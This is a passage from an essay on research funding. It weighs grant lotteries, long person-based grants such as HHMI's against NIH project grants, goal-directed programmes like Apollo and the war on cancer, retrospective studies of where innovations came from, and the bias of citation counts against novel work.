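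This part of the case rests mainly on theory. As of 2018, nobody had compared the efficiency of competitions and partial lotteries in practice. A draw that only breaks ties would save applicants almost no effort, since they can't know beforehand that they will be tied. *Rethink funding by putting the lottery first* proposes holding the draw before the review, and its simulations suggest that this could free substantial resources. An early draw would also exclude many good proposals before anyone had read them.

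The stepping-stone argument also requires that lotteries lead to more discoveries. They did in Avin's simulations, under favourable assumptions, but none of the funders' schemes has yet produced comparable evidence. Fang and Casadevall compare lotteries to index funds, which usually do as well as professional stock-pickers. The analogy is imperfect because an index fund buys every share, including the one that rises most, whereas a lottery that funds 10 of 25 proposals has a 60% chance of missing the best one.

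Critics object that a lottery ignores what reviewers know. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a weak proposal can win while a clearly better one loses if the funder draws from everything above a threshold. Wang's results show that a lottery could lead to worse selections, since choosing rejected papers by average score did better than drawing them at random. But Wang's lottery included every rejected paper, whereas real funders limit the draw to proposals that have passed a review.

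Choosing by lottery among proposals near the funding line probably does little harm. When a US stimulus law allowed one NIH institute to fund 165 grants that had missed its usual cut-off, Danthi and colleagues (2015) found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar between them and 458 that had met it. A narrow lottery pool preserves most of the information in the reviewers' scores but gives little help to proposals that reviewers disliked for their novelty. Widening the pool helps those proposals but also admits more weak ones.

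Public funders must also explain their decisions to taxpayers and rejected applicants. Fang and Casadevall argue that governments already use lotteries for serious matters, such as conscription, and that bad luck is easier to accept than being told your work is inferior. Applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured the draw by about two to one, according to Liu and colleagues (2020), although people who chose to apply may be more sympathetic than others. When reviewers can't separate proposals, an agency can defend a draw more easily than an arbitrary ranking. A draw that happened to give all the money to one discipline would be harder to defend. *Assessment lotteries*, a guide from CoARA, a coalition for reforming research assessment, advises funders to admit openly that this could happen. With a golden ticket, the funder can ask the reviewer for written reasons, so someone remains answerable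 for the choice.

All these procedures choose among proposals that applicants have already written, so they can't fund the ideas that, according to Stanley, researchers leave out. Bolder applicants would still have to describe a project and say what it should achieve. A funder could drop that requirement by choosing researchers instead of projects and giving them several years to follow whatever they find.

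## Long grants to people: the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the NIH

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, appoints biologists as investigators, supports them while they stay at their universities, and lets them change direction. In the 1990s an appointment lasted five years. The first review was lenient, and an investigator who lost the appointment still had two years of funding to wind down. The NIH's standard grant, the R01, instead funds a proposed project for a few years. When the money runs out, researchers compete for a renewal that depends heavily on what they have produced.

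The NIH didn't intend to hold scientists to a plan. According to Sampat, its 1946 announcement promised that a grant would not imply "any degree of Federal control, supervision, or direction". R01 applicants still choose their own subjects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the NIH differ mainly in how much scientists must say about their work beforehand and what happens if it goes badly at first.

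### Why a funder might tolerate early failure

The economist Gustavo Manso modelled this choice in "Motivating Innovation" (2011). In his model, a scientist can use a familiar method or try a new one, and an early trial shows her whether the new one is worth using again.

Suppose her work has two stages. The familiar method succeeds half the time at each stage. The new method either always works or never works, and she gives it a 35% chance. If it fails, she can go back to the familiar method for the second stage. Her expected number of successes is:

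Familiar method: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

New method: 0.35 + 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.5) = 1.025

The new method is slightly better overall, although it is more likely to fail at the first stage. Now suppose the funder ends the grant after a first-stage failure:

Familiar method: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

New method: 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70

The familiar method is now the better choice, because a scientist who tries the new one and fails can't go back. But in this example, the threat of losing the grant changes her decision only if the new method's chance of working is between about 33% and 37.5%. Rewarding late success has a larger effect. If she keeps the grant whatever happens and is rewarded only for success in the second stage, her chance of a reward is 50% with the familiar method and 67.5% with the new one.

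Manso concludes that a funder who wants exploration should tolerate early failure and reward late success. The funder needs to do both, because tolerance alone would also protect a scientist who did nothing. But a funder can go too far by counting only the second stage. The scientist then gains by trying a method with a 5% chance of working, even though this cuts the expected number of successes over both stages from 1 to 0.575.

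This theory doesn't require goals to be deceptive. The scientist and her funder could both want a treatment for a particular disease, and letting her fail at first might still be worthwhile. Evidence that HHMI's terms work would therefore support patience, but it wouldn't show that a funder should do without objectives.

### What happened to HHMI's investigators

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) followed 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with 393 scientists who relied on NIH grants and had won prestigious early-career awards from other foundations, such as Pew and Searle. Comparing them with the average NIH grantee would have been unfair, because HHMI picks scientists who are already doing very well.

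The award winners still differed from the HHMI group, so Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment from his or her career up to that point. They gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled appointees. In one common version of this method, a comparison scientist with an estimated probability *p* gets a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). One with a 50% chance of appointment gets a weight of 1, while one with a 10% chance gets about 0.11.

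They also compared changes over time, which removes any fixed difference in ability between the groups. If an investigator went from two highly cited papers to five while similar controls went from two to three, the estimated effect would be two papers, the investigator's gain of three minus the controls' gain of one.

The appointment raised total publications by an estimated 39%, and publications in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops than the controls did. Azoulay and colleagues defined a flop as a paper that was cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for age. Changes in the subject terms on the investigators' papers suggested that they had moved into newer topics.

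Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as evidence that HHMI investigators took more risks, and that HHMI had not simply picked people whose careers were about to take off. But if investigators published 39% more papers of every kind, they would have about 39% more flops without taking any extra risk, so the flops are weaker evidence than they seem. The increase in highly cited papers is harder to explain by volume, since their share of total output rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level (1.96 / 1.39). Still, greater risk should increase the share of failures as well as successes, and here only the successes grew faster than total output.

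### What the comparison cannot separate

An HHMI appointment changes several things at once, but the most obvious problem is selection. HHMI's judges may have noticed promise that publication records didn't yet show, such as an exciting unpublished result. Weighting by past careers can't correct for that, and neither can comparing changes over time, because the scientists would have improved without the appointment.

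Money is another possible explanation. HHMI investigators can also hold NIH grants, so the appointment may pay for a larger laboratory. That would explain the rise in total publications, and perhaps some of the highly cited work if ambitious experiments need expensive equipment. Prestige could also help by attracting better students and more attention to each paper. When success is measured by citations, it is hard to tell a better paper from one that more people noticed.

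Franzoni and Veugelers cite studies in which academics moved further from their earlier research and produced more novel work once they had the job security of tenure. Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham tried to isolate the effect of grant length in "Money, Time, and Grant Design" (2023), which surveyed American academics about hypothetical grants of randomly chosen size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on professors without tenure. The effects were small, and respondents would give up very little money for more time. This suggests that a longer grant alone would not make an ordinary NIH grantee equivalent to an HHMI investigator.

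Of the features of long grants to people, freedom from a stated project matters most to Stanley and Lehman, and its effect is the hardest to isolate. In a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a private scheme that made quick decisions, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands didn't constrain them. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) cites this as a sign that funders' tolerance for risk affects what scientists study. The survey suggests that many scientists feel constrained, but not that their preferred projects would turn out better. Freedom to change direction is useful only if scientists can judge reasonably well when to use it, and Franzoni and Veugelers describe research by Hill and colleagues (2025) in which the impact of scientists' work fell steeply as they moved further from their previous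 work.

NIH grantees also have more freedom than the description of an R01 implies. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's data, only about 40% of the papers that investigators published during a grant acknowledged that grant. Most investigators had other work under way, often with other NIH money. Azoulay and Li give the example of Gleevec, a leukaemia drug that built on NIH-funded research from the 1960s to the 1980s, some of it under grants to study vascular disease. Much of that research came long before anyone thought of the treatment. HHMI and NIH investigators therefore differ less in freedom than they would if NIH grantees had to follow a fixed plan.

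### Risk and renewal at the NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt tested the other half of the comparison, the claim that the NIH's renewal system discourages risk. They examined 103,164 periods of R01 funding between 1980 and 2015, of which the NIH renewed 45.2%. Because they couldn't read the applications, they judged how risky a project was from the papers it had produced, using four measures:

- **Extreme outcomes** are the gap between the citation ranks of a grant's most and least successful papers.
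- **Disruption** is high when later papers cite the grant's work without citing the older work it built on.
- **Pivoting** is the share of pairs of subject terms that the scientist had not used in the previous five years.
- **Standing out** is the share of pairs that no other scientist funded through the same committee and institute had proposed that year.

They adjusted for the scientist's age, past citations and earlier funding, among other things. The table shows how many percentage points renewal rates differed from those of grants in the middle of each scale.

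| Measure | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

These gaps are reductions of 9.5% to 24.4% relative to the usual renewal rate. On every measure, however, the safest grants gained more than the riskiest ones lost. For disruption, about four-fifths of the gap came from the success of the least disruptive grants. The NIH seems to reward steady continuation more than it punishes risk-taking, perhaps because researchers who build on earlier findings have an obvious next stage to propose.

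Azoulay and Greenblatt describe these results as correlations. Some scientists may not have applied for renewal, but they thought most did, because the 35.9% renewal rate in their data was close to the 34.5% success rate for renewal applications in 2015. A more basic problem is that a bold project that failed can leave the same record as a poor one. A grant that produced one excellent paper and one that everybody ignored counts as risky on the first measure, even if the ignored paper was merely careless. Reviewers who marked down such a grant might have been judging its quality correctly.

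By contrast, grants with more novel papers, meaning those that used recently introduced combinations of subject terms, were more likely to win renewal, and the advantage was about as large as the risk penalty. Other competitions penalize novelty, and the difference may be that reviewers considering a renewal, like those judging a journal manuscript, can see some results. If reviewers accept novelty only after it has worked, the scientist carries the risk of the first attempt, which is the problem that Manso's tolerance of early failure is meant to solve.

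To judge whether the NIH is too cautious, Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at the risky grants that were renewed. On all four measures, patents cited later work from these grants more often than later work from safer ones. This hints that risky projects had to meet a higher standard, as does the success of Britain's interdisciplinary teams, but it doesn't show how the risky projects that narrowly missed renewal would have done. The relationship also reversed for extreme outcomes when Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the earlier grant's productivity.

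The penalty was generally larger for new investigators, who have the least evidence to reassure a panel. It seemed smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate. HHMI gives freedom to scientists who have already impressed their colleagues, so the people most constrained by the ordinary system may benefit less from it.

### Permission to take small risks

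A cheaper alternative is to let officials make a few small exploratory grants alongside the usual ones. The US National Science Foundation did this through Small Grants for Exploratory Research, which let programme officers bypass outside review. The officers were cautious in using it. They could spend up to 5% of their budgets this way, but Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander, who evaluated the scheme in 2013, found that they spent less than 1% on average.

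Officers had to take this money from the budgets that also paid for proposals approved by reviewers. An officer who backed a failure could not have defended the choice by citing anyone else's judgement, and would have funded one fewer conventional grant that year. Manso's argument applies to officials as well as scientists, since officials also need some assurance that an early failure won't count against them. The low spending may instead mean that officers saw few exploratory ideas worth funding. Either way, allowing undirected work doesn't guarantee that much of it will happen.

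Brookings (2023) points out that the NIH's R21 grants are unlikely to encourage risk because they are small and short. Scientists often use them to prepare for an R01 application, which gives them a strong reason to publish something quickly. The NIH also has larger awards specifically for high-risk research, but in 2021 it made only 106 of them, equal to 1.4% of its R01-type awards, so they leave the incentives of almost all scientists unchanged.

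### What a randomised test would look like

A funder could test the parts of HHMI's approach separately by choosing grantees in the usual way and then changing the terms for some of them at random. Azoulay (2023) proposed several such experiments in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, a paper for a project on reforming the NIH. In one, the NIH would tell randomly chosen R01 winners that their grants would last between one and five years longer than planned. In another, it would excuse some winners from annual progress reports and encourage them to follow their research wherever it led. In a third, it would tell some winners at the start that their renewal applications should contain no preliminary data, so they could plan something bolder for the next grant.

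Combining the first two experiments would be especially informative. Some scientists would get a longer grant, some would be excused from progress reports, some would get both, and the rest would get neither. Everyone would receive the same money per year. Since the funder would assign the terms after choosing the winners, selection and prestige couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Any gain among those excused from reports would be better evidence for undirected work than the HHMI comparison, in which the scientists had both freedom and security.

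Longer grants would be expensive to test. Extending 100 grants by three years would cost as much as 60 new five-year grants. A recent NIH policy has created a related problem. The agency now pays for more multi-year grants in a lump sum, which leaves less money for other applicants. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number of researchers who won R01s fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, and that NIH leaders thought the policy had probably contributed to the drop among early-career researchers.

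Breakthroughs are also rare, so a small trial could miss a worthwhile improvement. Suppose an ordinary grant produces an average of 0.2 papers in the most-cited 1%, and that such papers appear independently of one another. The funder would need about 120 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. It would need about 2,200 in each, or roughly three-quarters of all R01 winners in 2025, to have the same chance of detecting a 20% increase. The results would also take years.

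Azoulay thought the biggest obstacle might be the NIH's own attitude toward risk. An older NIH scheme, the MERIT award, already gave some grantees extra years, but he knew of no rigorous evaluation of it, and only applicants with scores in the top 2% could receive one. He noted that the people who are best at impressing a panel aren't necessarily those whose curiosity the system restrains. His experiments were still proposals in 2023. In a survey revised in January 2026, Franzoni and Veugelers still considered it unclear whether HHMI's results came from how it selected scientists or from its longer and more permissive funding.

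Even a successful trial would only compare giving researchers freedom with funding them for the fairly modest aims of an R01 grant. The strong version of Stanley and Lehman's argument concerns much more distant goals, where a funder commits to one result before anyone knows all the steps.

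## Programmes with a fixed goal: the Moon landing, the genome and the war on cancer

Governments have funded several goal-directed programmes, meaning research programmes organised around one declared result. Apollo and the Human Genome Project both achieved theirs by their deadlines, which is a problem for the strong version of Stanley and Lehman's argument. The American war on cancer and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project had goals that seemed no less plausible at the time, but they failed to reach them.

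### Apollo

On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. The only American who had flown in space by then was Alan Shepard, whose 15-minute flight did not reach orbit.

By 1961, planning for a Moon landing was much further along than spaceflight itself. Logsdon (1970), in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*, writes that the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and his team had already drawn up plans for a lunar outpost for the US Army. NASA's planners chose a Moon landing as their long-term goal in 1959, and by the end of February 1961 a NASA task force had concluded that a landing by 1967 was feasible. In April, von Braun told Vice President Johnson that a landing would require a rocket with about ten times the performance of the Soviet Union's existing rockets.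 Logsdon concludes that the landing required no technological breakthroughs, only an extension of what engineers had built or were studying in 1961.

The engineers had not yet chosen a route. The obvious plan was to land the whole spacecraft on the Moon and take off again. The alternative, lunar-orbit rendezvous, was to leave the main ship circling the Moon, send down a small lander and join the two again afterwards. *Lessons from the Lunar Module Program* describes this technique as novel when engineers at Grumman, an aircraft manufacturer, sent NASA their study of it ten days before Kennedy's speech. It looks like a detour, because two ships have to meet a quarter of a million miles from help, but the engineers could calculate in advance how much weight it would save. The robots in Lehman and Stanley's mazes had no map with which to judge a detour. NASA adopted lunar-orbit rendezvous in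 1962, and two astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969.

Kennedy chose the goal to restore American prestige after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit, not to promote discovery. He had asked Johnson for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". President Eisenhower's science advisers had estimated the cost at $34 billion to $46 billion and told him that the scientific knowledge would not justify it. Apollo is therefore good evidence that people can reach an ambitious objective by pursuing it directly, but we can learn little from it about whether funding an objective is a good way to gain scientific knowledge.

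### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA within 15 years, for about $3 billion. In 1977, Frederick Sanger had published a practical method of reading DNA, and by 1990 laboratories could buy machines that automated much of it. Researchers had already read the complete DNA of several viruses. The longest had about 230,000 letters, and the human genome is about 13,000 times longer.

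The main unknowns in the Human Genome Project were cost and assembly. The budget came to about $1 a letter, including mapping and administration, when reading alone still cost several dollars a letter. Human DNA also contains many repeated stretches, which are hard to put in the right order. The planners started with maps of the chromosomes and with smaller organisms such as yeast, which gave them practice and time for the price to fall. In 1998 a private company, Celera, started a competing project with a different method, which relied on computers to assemble random fragments of the whole genome.

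The public genome project met the part of its promise that had a clear endpoint. In April 2003 it announced that it had finished, two years early and slightly under budget, although its sequence still had gaps and researchers didn't read the last 8% or so of the genome until 2022. Medical benefits came much more slowly than many supporters had hoped.

### The war on cancer and the Fifth Generation

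The campaigners behind the war on cancer had Apollo in mind. In January 1971, President Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort that had taken men to the Moon, and he signed the National Cancer Act that December. Some promoters hoped for a cure by the US bicentenary in 1976. According to Sampat, the philanthropist Mary Lasker and her allies were so frustrated by the NIH's inability to target specific problems through peer review that they tried to take the National Cancer Institute out of the agency.

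Doctors could already cure some patients with childhood leukaemia or Hodgkin's disease by combining drugs. But nobody knew what turned a normal cell into a cancerous one, or whether different cancers had a common cause. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because people smoke less.

The money did pay for stepping stones. Many researchers in the 1970s looked for viruses that cause human cancer and found few. But work on animal viruses helped biologists discover that normal cells carry genes that can drive cancer when they change, and many later drugs depend on that discovery. Stanley and Lehman could fairly cite this as a valuable result that nobody had planned. However, politicians had funded the field generously because they wanted a cure, so having that objective helped make the discovery possible.

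Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The ministry planned to spend several hundred million dollars over ten years on computers that could reason, understand speech and converse in ordinary language. The designers relied on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Small programs of this kind existed, and engineers had some idea of how to make many processors work together, but nobody had a theory of how faster deduction would enable a computer to understand language.

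By 1992 the project's engineers had built machines with hundreds of processors that carried out logical deductions very quickly but couldn't hold a conversation. Ordinary computers had meanwhile improved so much that few customers wanted specialised ones. Of the four programmes, this one most resembles the hard maze, because the engineers made steady progress on a reasonable-looking measure, deductions per second, and came little closer to the goal.

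### Whether anyone can tell beforehand

Stanley and Lehman reply to the Apollo example that a goal works as a guide when the remaining steps are known. But Apollo needed a giant rocket, a lander and a way to join two ships in space, none of which existed in 1961, so it was ambitious by their own definition. Apollo stops being a counterexample only if a stepping stone means a discovery that nobody yet knows how to make. This is a sensible reading, but it narrows the strong version of the argument, which then applies to goals with unknown steps rather than to large goals in general.

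It is still a problem to judge the steps before the outcome is known, but Logsdon proposed a test. In January 1970, almost two years before the National Cancer Act, he argued that a government should begin an "Apollo-like" undertaking only if it can establish with some confidence, at the time of the decision, that the objective is feasible. Sampat quotes a similar distinction from a 1955 report on American medical research, in which success with a new weapon of war can come by plan, while success against a disease may depend on "the accidental discovery of the solitary worker".

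Neither text would have settled the matter in 1971. Logsdon thought the Apollo approach could suit a wide range of problems. He cited the physicist Alvin Weinberg's list of problems that might have technological remedies, including poverty and air pollution, and added some aspects of health to it. A supporter of the war on cancer could have quoted him. The 1955 report was too pessimistic about medicine, since American officials had directed wartime research that led to the mass production of penicillin. But doctors had already treated patients with the drug, and the remaining problem was largely how to make enough of it.

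A funder needs signs that an outsider could check on the day of the decision. Three seem useful:

- **A working prototype.** Somebody has already done the thing on a small scale, or done a substantial part of it.
- **A known mechanism.** Somebody can explain why the thing should work and estimate the size of the gap, as von Braun did for the rocket.
- **A list of engineering tasks.** Planners can divide the problem among separate teams, and each team can tell when it has finished.

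| Programme | Working prototype at the start | Known mechanism | Engineering tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1961 | Crewed flights, but no Moon rocket or lander | Yes | Yes | Reached in 1969 |
| Human Genome Project, 1990 | Complete virus genomes | Yes | Yes | Reached in 2003, with gaps |
| War on cancer, 1971 | Cures for a few cancers | No | No | Missed |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Small reasoning programs | No | For the hardware only | Missed |

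The prototype is the least informative sign, because all four programmes had something an optimist could call a prototype. The mechanism distinguishes the programmes best. In 1971 nobody could have measured how far medicine was from a cure for cancer.

These judgements are easy to make for someone who knows the results. A better test would be to have several experts score programmes that are starting now, publish the scores, and later compare them with the results. Past forecasts suggest that some of the scores would be wrong. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way to control nuclear fusion for energy within two decades. Physicists understood the reaction, and the hydrogen bomb had shown how much energy it releases, yet seventy years later there is still no fusion power station. A defender of the signs could say that a bomb isn't a prototype of a power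 station, or that the list of tasks in 1955 left out the hardest ones. Both points are true, but the signs are supposed to rule out excuses of this kind.

The signs are probably more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If nobody can describe a mechanism, a funder has good reason not to set a deadline or put all the money behind one plan. But even a programme whose mechanism someone can describe may take several times longer than promised.

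### Counting where results came from

Four programmes are too few to show how often directed research succeeds, and people don't pick their examples at random. Scientists remember the bacterium from Yellowstone because it led to a method of copying DNA, and they rarely discuss the ones that led to nothing. Similarly, admirers of grand projects seldom mention the nuclear-powered aircraft that Kennedy cancelled two months before he announced the goal of a Moon landing. The US had spent about 15 years and $1 billion on it.

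In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to replace such stories with a count. The *Project Hindsight Final Report* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covers 20 weapon systems and other major pieces of equipment, including the Polaris missile and a transport aircraft. Teams of specialists compared each system with an older one that did roughly the same job, picked out the new technology and traced it back to 710 "events", each made up of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

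For 61% of the events, the researchers were trying to meet a specific system's requirements. More than 85% of the technological events took place after a group working on an application had defined the problem. In a 1967 summary of the project in *Science*, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson attributed 0.3% of the events, or about two, to undirected scientific research.

A comparison of spending also favoured the Department of Defense. It had spent about $10 billion on research in the main period of the study, while industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If all the money had been equally useful, about 60% of the knowledge in the weapons would have come from work the department supported. The teams credited 95% of it to work the department had supported directly or indirectly. This is impressive, although a department that designs weapons is more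 likely to use research it commissioned for that purpose.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's undirected research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a technique in chemistry. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) reports that about 70% of the events in these histories were "non-mission" research, which had no practical application in view. The history of ferrites, which were used as computer memory in the 1950s, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895.

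Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the Hindsight and TRACES researchers looked. The Hindsight teams ignored everything before the end of the Second World War, so they could trace the Polaris missile, which entered service in 1960, back only 15 years. The TRACES researchers went back to the 1850s and found that non-mission research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so the Hindsight rules would have excluded most of it. The Hindsight teams also found that directed basic research took about nine years to appear in a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

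The comparison with older equipment also excluded any physics that both the old missile and the new one relied on. The teams were therefore measuring what improves a weapon from one generation to the next, and Stanley and Lehman agree that goals work for that kind of improvement.

Another problem with counting events is that each one has the same weight. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, the creation of the transistor was one of the few events that the Hindsight teams attributed to basic science. It counts as one of 710 events, or 0.14% of the total, the same as a minor improvement to a torpedo.

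TRACES also has weaknesses. It covered only five innovations, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine notes that the case for the NSF's budget would have been weaker if the Hindsight results were right. The magazine also argues that studying a longer period doesn't automatically vindicate basic research. If science contributed less to recent technologies than to older ones, researchers would have to look further back in each new study to find science contributing the same share.

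Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, used a similar method in "Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science" (1976). They asked doctors to name the most important advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years, and took the top ten. Many specialists helped them choose 529 articles that had been essential to those advances. Of these articles, 41% reported work that had no clinical purpose when it was done.

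Scientists liked this result, but it depends heavily on who decides which research was essential. Jonathan Grant and colleagues (2003) used citations to trace the research behind advances in intensive care for newborn babies, and classed between 2% and 21% of it as basic, depending on the method. Comroe and Dripps had put the figure at 62%. The two studies cover different branches of medicine, but the gap is too large to treat either figure as a general fact about research.

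All these studies start from a success and work backwards, so they can't show how productive each kind of research was. Suppose undirected research produced 70 of the 100 events behind an innovation but received 90% of the money. Directed research would then have produced the other 30 events with 10% of the money, making it almost four times as productive per dollar. A funder would also need to know about the work that led nowhere, which histories of successful products leave out.

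### Patents for a different disease

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by starting with the grants. They linked NIH grants between 1980 and 2005 to the papers that acknowledged them, and those papers to the patents that cited them. Most NIH institutes are responsible for a disease or a part of the body, so they could check whether money for one disease led to patents for another.

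The NIH may give more money to promising areas that companies would have entered anyway, so simply comparing grants with patents would have been misleading. Azoulay and colleagues instead looked at applications close to the funding cut-off. If an area of research has ten borderline applications, about five should succeed. If seven happen to succeed, the area receives two extra grants for reasons that have little to do with its promise. The researchers then measured how these extra grants affected patents by private companies.

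An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents, or one for every two or three grants. A separate calculation by disease gave 1.4 more patents for the disease the money was meant for and 2.2 more for other diseases, which is why these figures don't add up to 2.7. They are also imprecise, and a simpler method without windfalls gave 2.7 for the intended disease and 2.3 for others. A cautious conclusion is that about half the extra patents were for other diseases.

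An official who judged cancer grants only by their results for cancer would therefore miss about half of what they produced. This finding supports the idea that stepping stones often lead somewhere unexpected. Unlike the anecdotes, it is based on tens of thousands of grants, including those that led to no patents.

It doesn't follow that the NIH should stop funding by disease. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres. If they were of equal size, and grants were no more likely to lead to patents for their own disease than for any other, 26 out of 27 patents would fall outside the funding institute's area. The actual figure is nearer half, so the disease a grant is assigned to strongly influences which disease its results apply to. The assigned disease is also a loose description of what the scientists wanted. In the researchers' own example, the National Cancer Institute might fund a study of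 cell division in frog embryos, and the biologist running it may never have had cancer as an objective.

A practical aim also made little difference to whether grants led to patents. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) describes a related study of more than 365,000 grants, in which Danielle Li, Azoulay and Sampat found no significant difference between basic and applied research in how often it contributed to patents. About 35% of grants directly concerned with a disease led to patents, compared with 30% of the others. This is at most weak evidence against the claim that ambitious objectives are usually self-defeating, because most grants have modest aims and a patent is a long way from a cure. Azoulay and colleagues found that even after 20 years, fewer than 5% of grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug.

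### Fixed goals with several routes

Some funders set a goal without committing to one way of reaching it. The best known is DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Its programme managers serve for a few years, choose a difficult technical goal, pay several teams to attempt it in different ways, and stop the projects that disappoint them.

The arithmetic favours this approach when the routes fail for different reasons. If each of five teams has an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

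1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that current knowledge is enough for any of them, and that each team has a 40% chance if it is. Each team still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is lower:

0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 0.46

Extra teams can't raise this figure above 50%. Before anyone understood how a cell becomes cancerous, many routes to a cure shared a weakness, so backing more of them would have helped less than it seemed.

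DARPA has both failed and succeeded with fixed goals. In 1983, partly in response to the Fifth Generation project, it began a programme called Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade and did not produce the machine intelligence its planners had described. In 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross about 140 miles of desert, and the best vehicle travelled less than eight miles. When DARPA repeated the race the next year over 132 miles, five vehicles finished. By then the necessary sensors and computers existed, and the teams could see one another's failures and try other approaches.

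Varying the routes doesn't remove the danger of deception. A manager who drops the team with the least visible progress is using the same rule that failed in the hard maze. The approach works better if she understands the field well enough to keep a project going when its early results look poor, which again depends on expert judgement.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began work in 2023, copies much of DARPA's method. Its directors first define a broad area, then set up a programme with a specific goal inside it. They also make small grants for other ideas in the same area. In Stanley's terms, the broad area is a constraint and the specific goal is an objective. ARIA is too young for anyone to judge its discoveries.

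X-Labs apply a similar idea to whole organisations. The Institute for Progress proposed them in 2025 as independent laboratories with long-term funding. That December, the NSF asked for comments on a plan to support full-time teams outside universities. The teams would control their own operations and receive money as they reached milestones. Stanley and Lehman would probably like the independence more than the milestones, since a team can only promise milestones that it can already foresee.

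Over the same period, governments have become more interested in what research is for. Franzoni and Veugelers describe growing attention to national priorities and tangible impact, along with tighter public funding in the US. An American executive order of August 2025 directed agencies to have senior political appointees review grants and to check that awards advance the president's priorities. That November, the NIH said its institutes would stop relying on fixed score cut-offs and weigh the agency's priorities alongside peer reviews. In Britain, the main public funder now budgets separately for curiosity-driven research and government priorities, which at least shows how large the undirected share is.

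A list of priorities isn't necessarily an objective in Stanley and Lehman's sense. If a government asks for more research on batteries and lets scientists decide what to study, it has set a constraint. The priority becomes an objective if officials rank every project by how much they expect it to advance that priority. Franzoni and Veugelers warn that targeted programmes can push scientists to produce results in ever shorter periods. They think this pressure is particularly harmful when funders measure results by citation counts.

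## Citation counts and benchmark scores as guides to research

A funder who relies on citation counts can miss discoveries in two ways. Researchers may game the measure, for instance by splitting one study into three papers that cite one another. Or they may pursue citations honestly and be led away from important work, because the work that will matter most in ten years has few citations now. Stanley and Lehman use "deception" only for the second problem. Auditors can catch some gaming, but auditing doesn't help with deception, because nobody has cheated.

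### Novel papers and late citations

*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) provides the best evidence that citation counts mislead even when nobody manipulates them. The study tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 for 14 years. Like the ERC study, it measured novelty by new pairs of cited journals, but it gave more weight to pairs whose journals had little in common. Only 11% of papers had any new pair. The study classed the top 1% in each field by this measure as highly novel and the other papers with new pairs as moderately novel.

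After 14 years, the odds of being among the most-cited 1% were 40% higher for highly novel papers than for comparable papers with no new pair. But highly novel papers were less likely to be in that group for the first three years, and moved ahead only from the fourth. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to move ahead. Standard indicators usually count citations over two or three years, so a funder who used them would underrate highly novel papers. The search program was misled in much the same way in the hard maze, where the robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it.

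In this case, though, the funder can avoid the problem by waiting. Wang and colleagues recommend longer citation periods and a wider set of indicators, and their case for novel work depends on long-run citations. The error comes from counting citations too early, which is a real problem for a scientist whose grant runs out in year four. Highly novel papers also have only a small advantage in absolute terms. If 10 in 1,000 ordinary papers reach the top 1%, about 14 in 1,000 highly novel ones do. The delay may also depend on how researchers measure novelty, because the study of peer review at 49 journals found that novel papers had slightly more citations even in their first year.

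They also found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with lower Impact Factors, a bias that waiting doesn't correct. The Impact Factor, which measures how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, was 18% lower than for comparable papers. A hiring committee that counts publications in leading journals will undervalue such a paper throughout its author's career. A committee from the author's own field may also miss the paper's influence, since novel papers were more likely to become highly cited in other fields but not in their own.

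### Paying Australian universities by the paper

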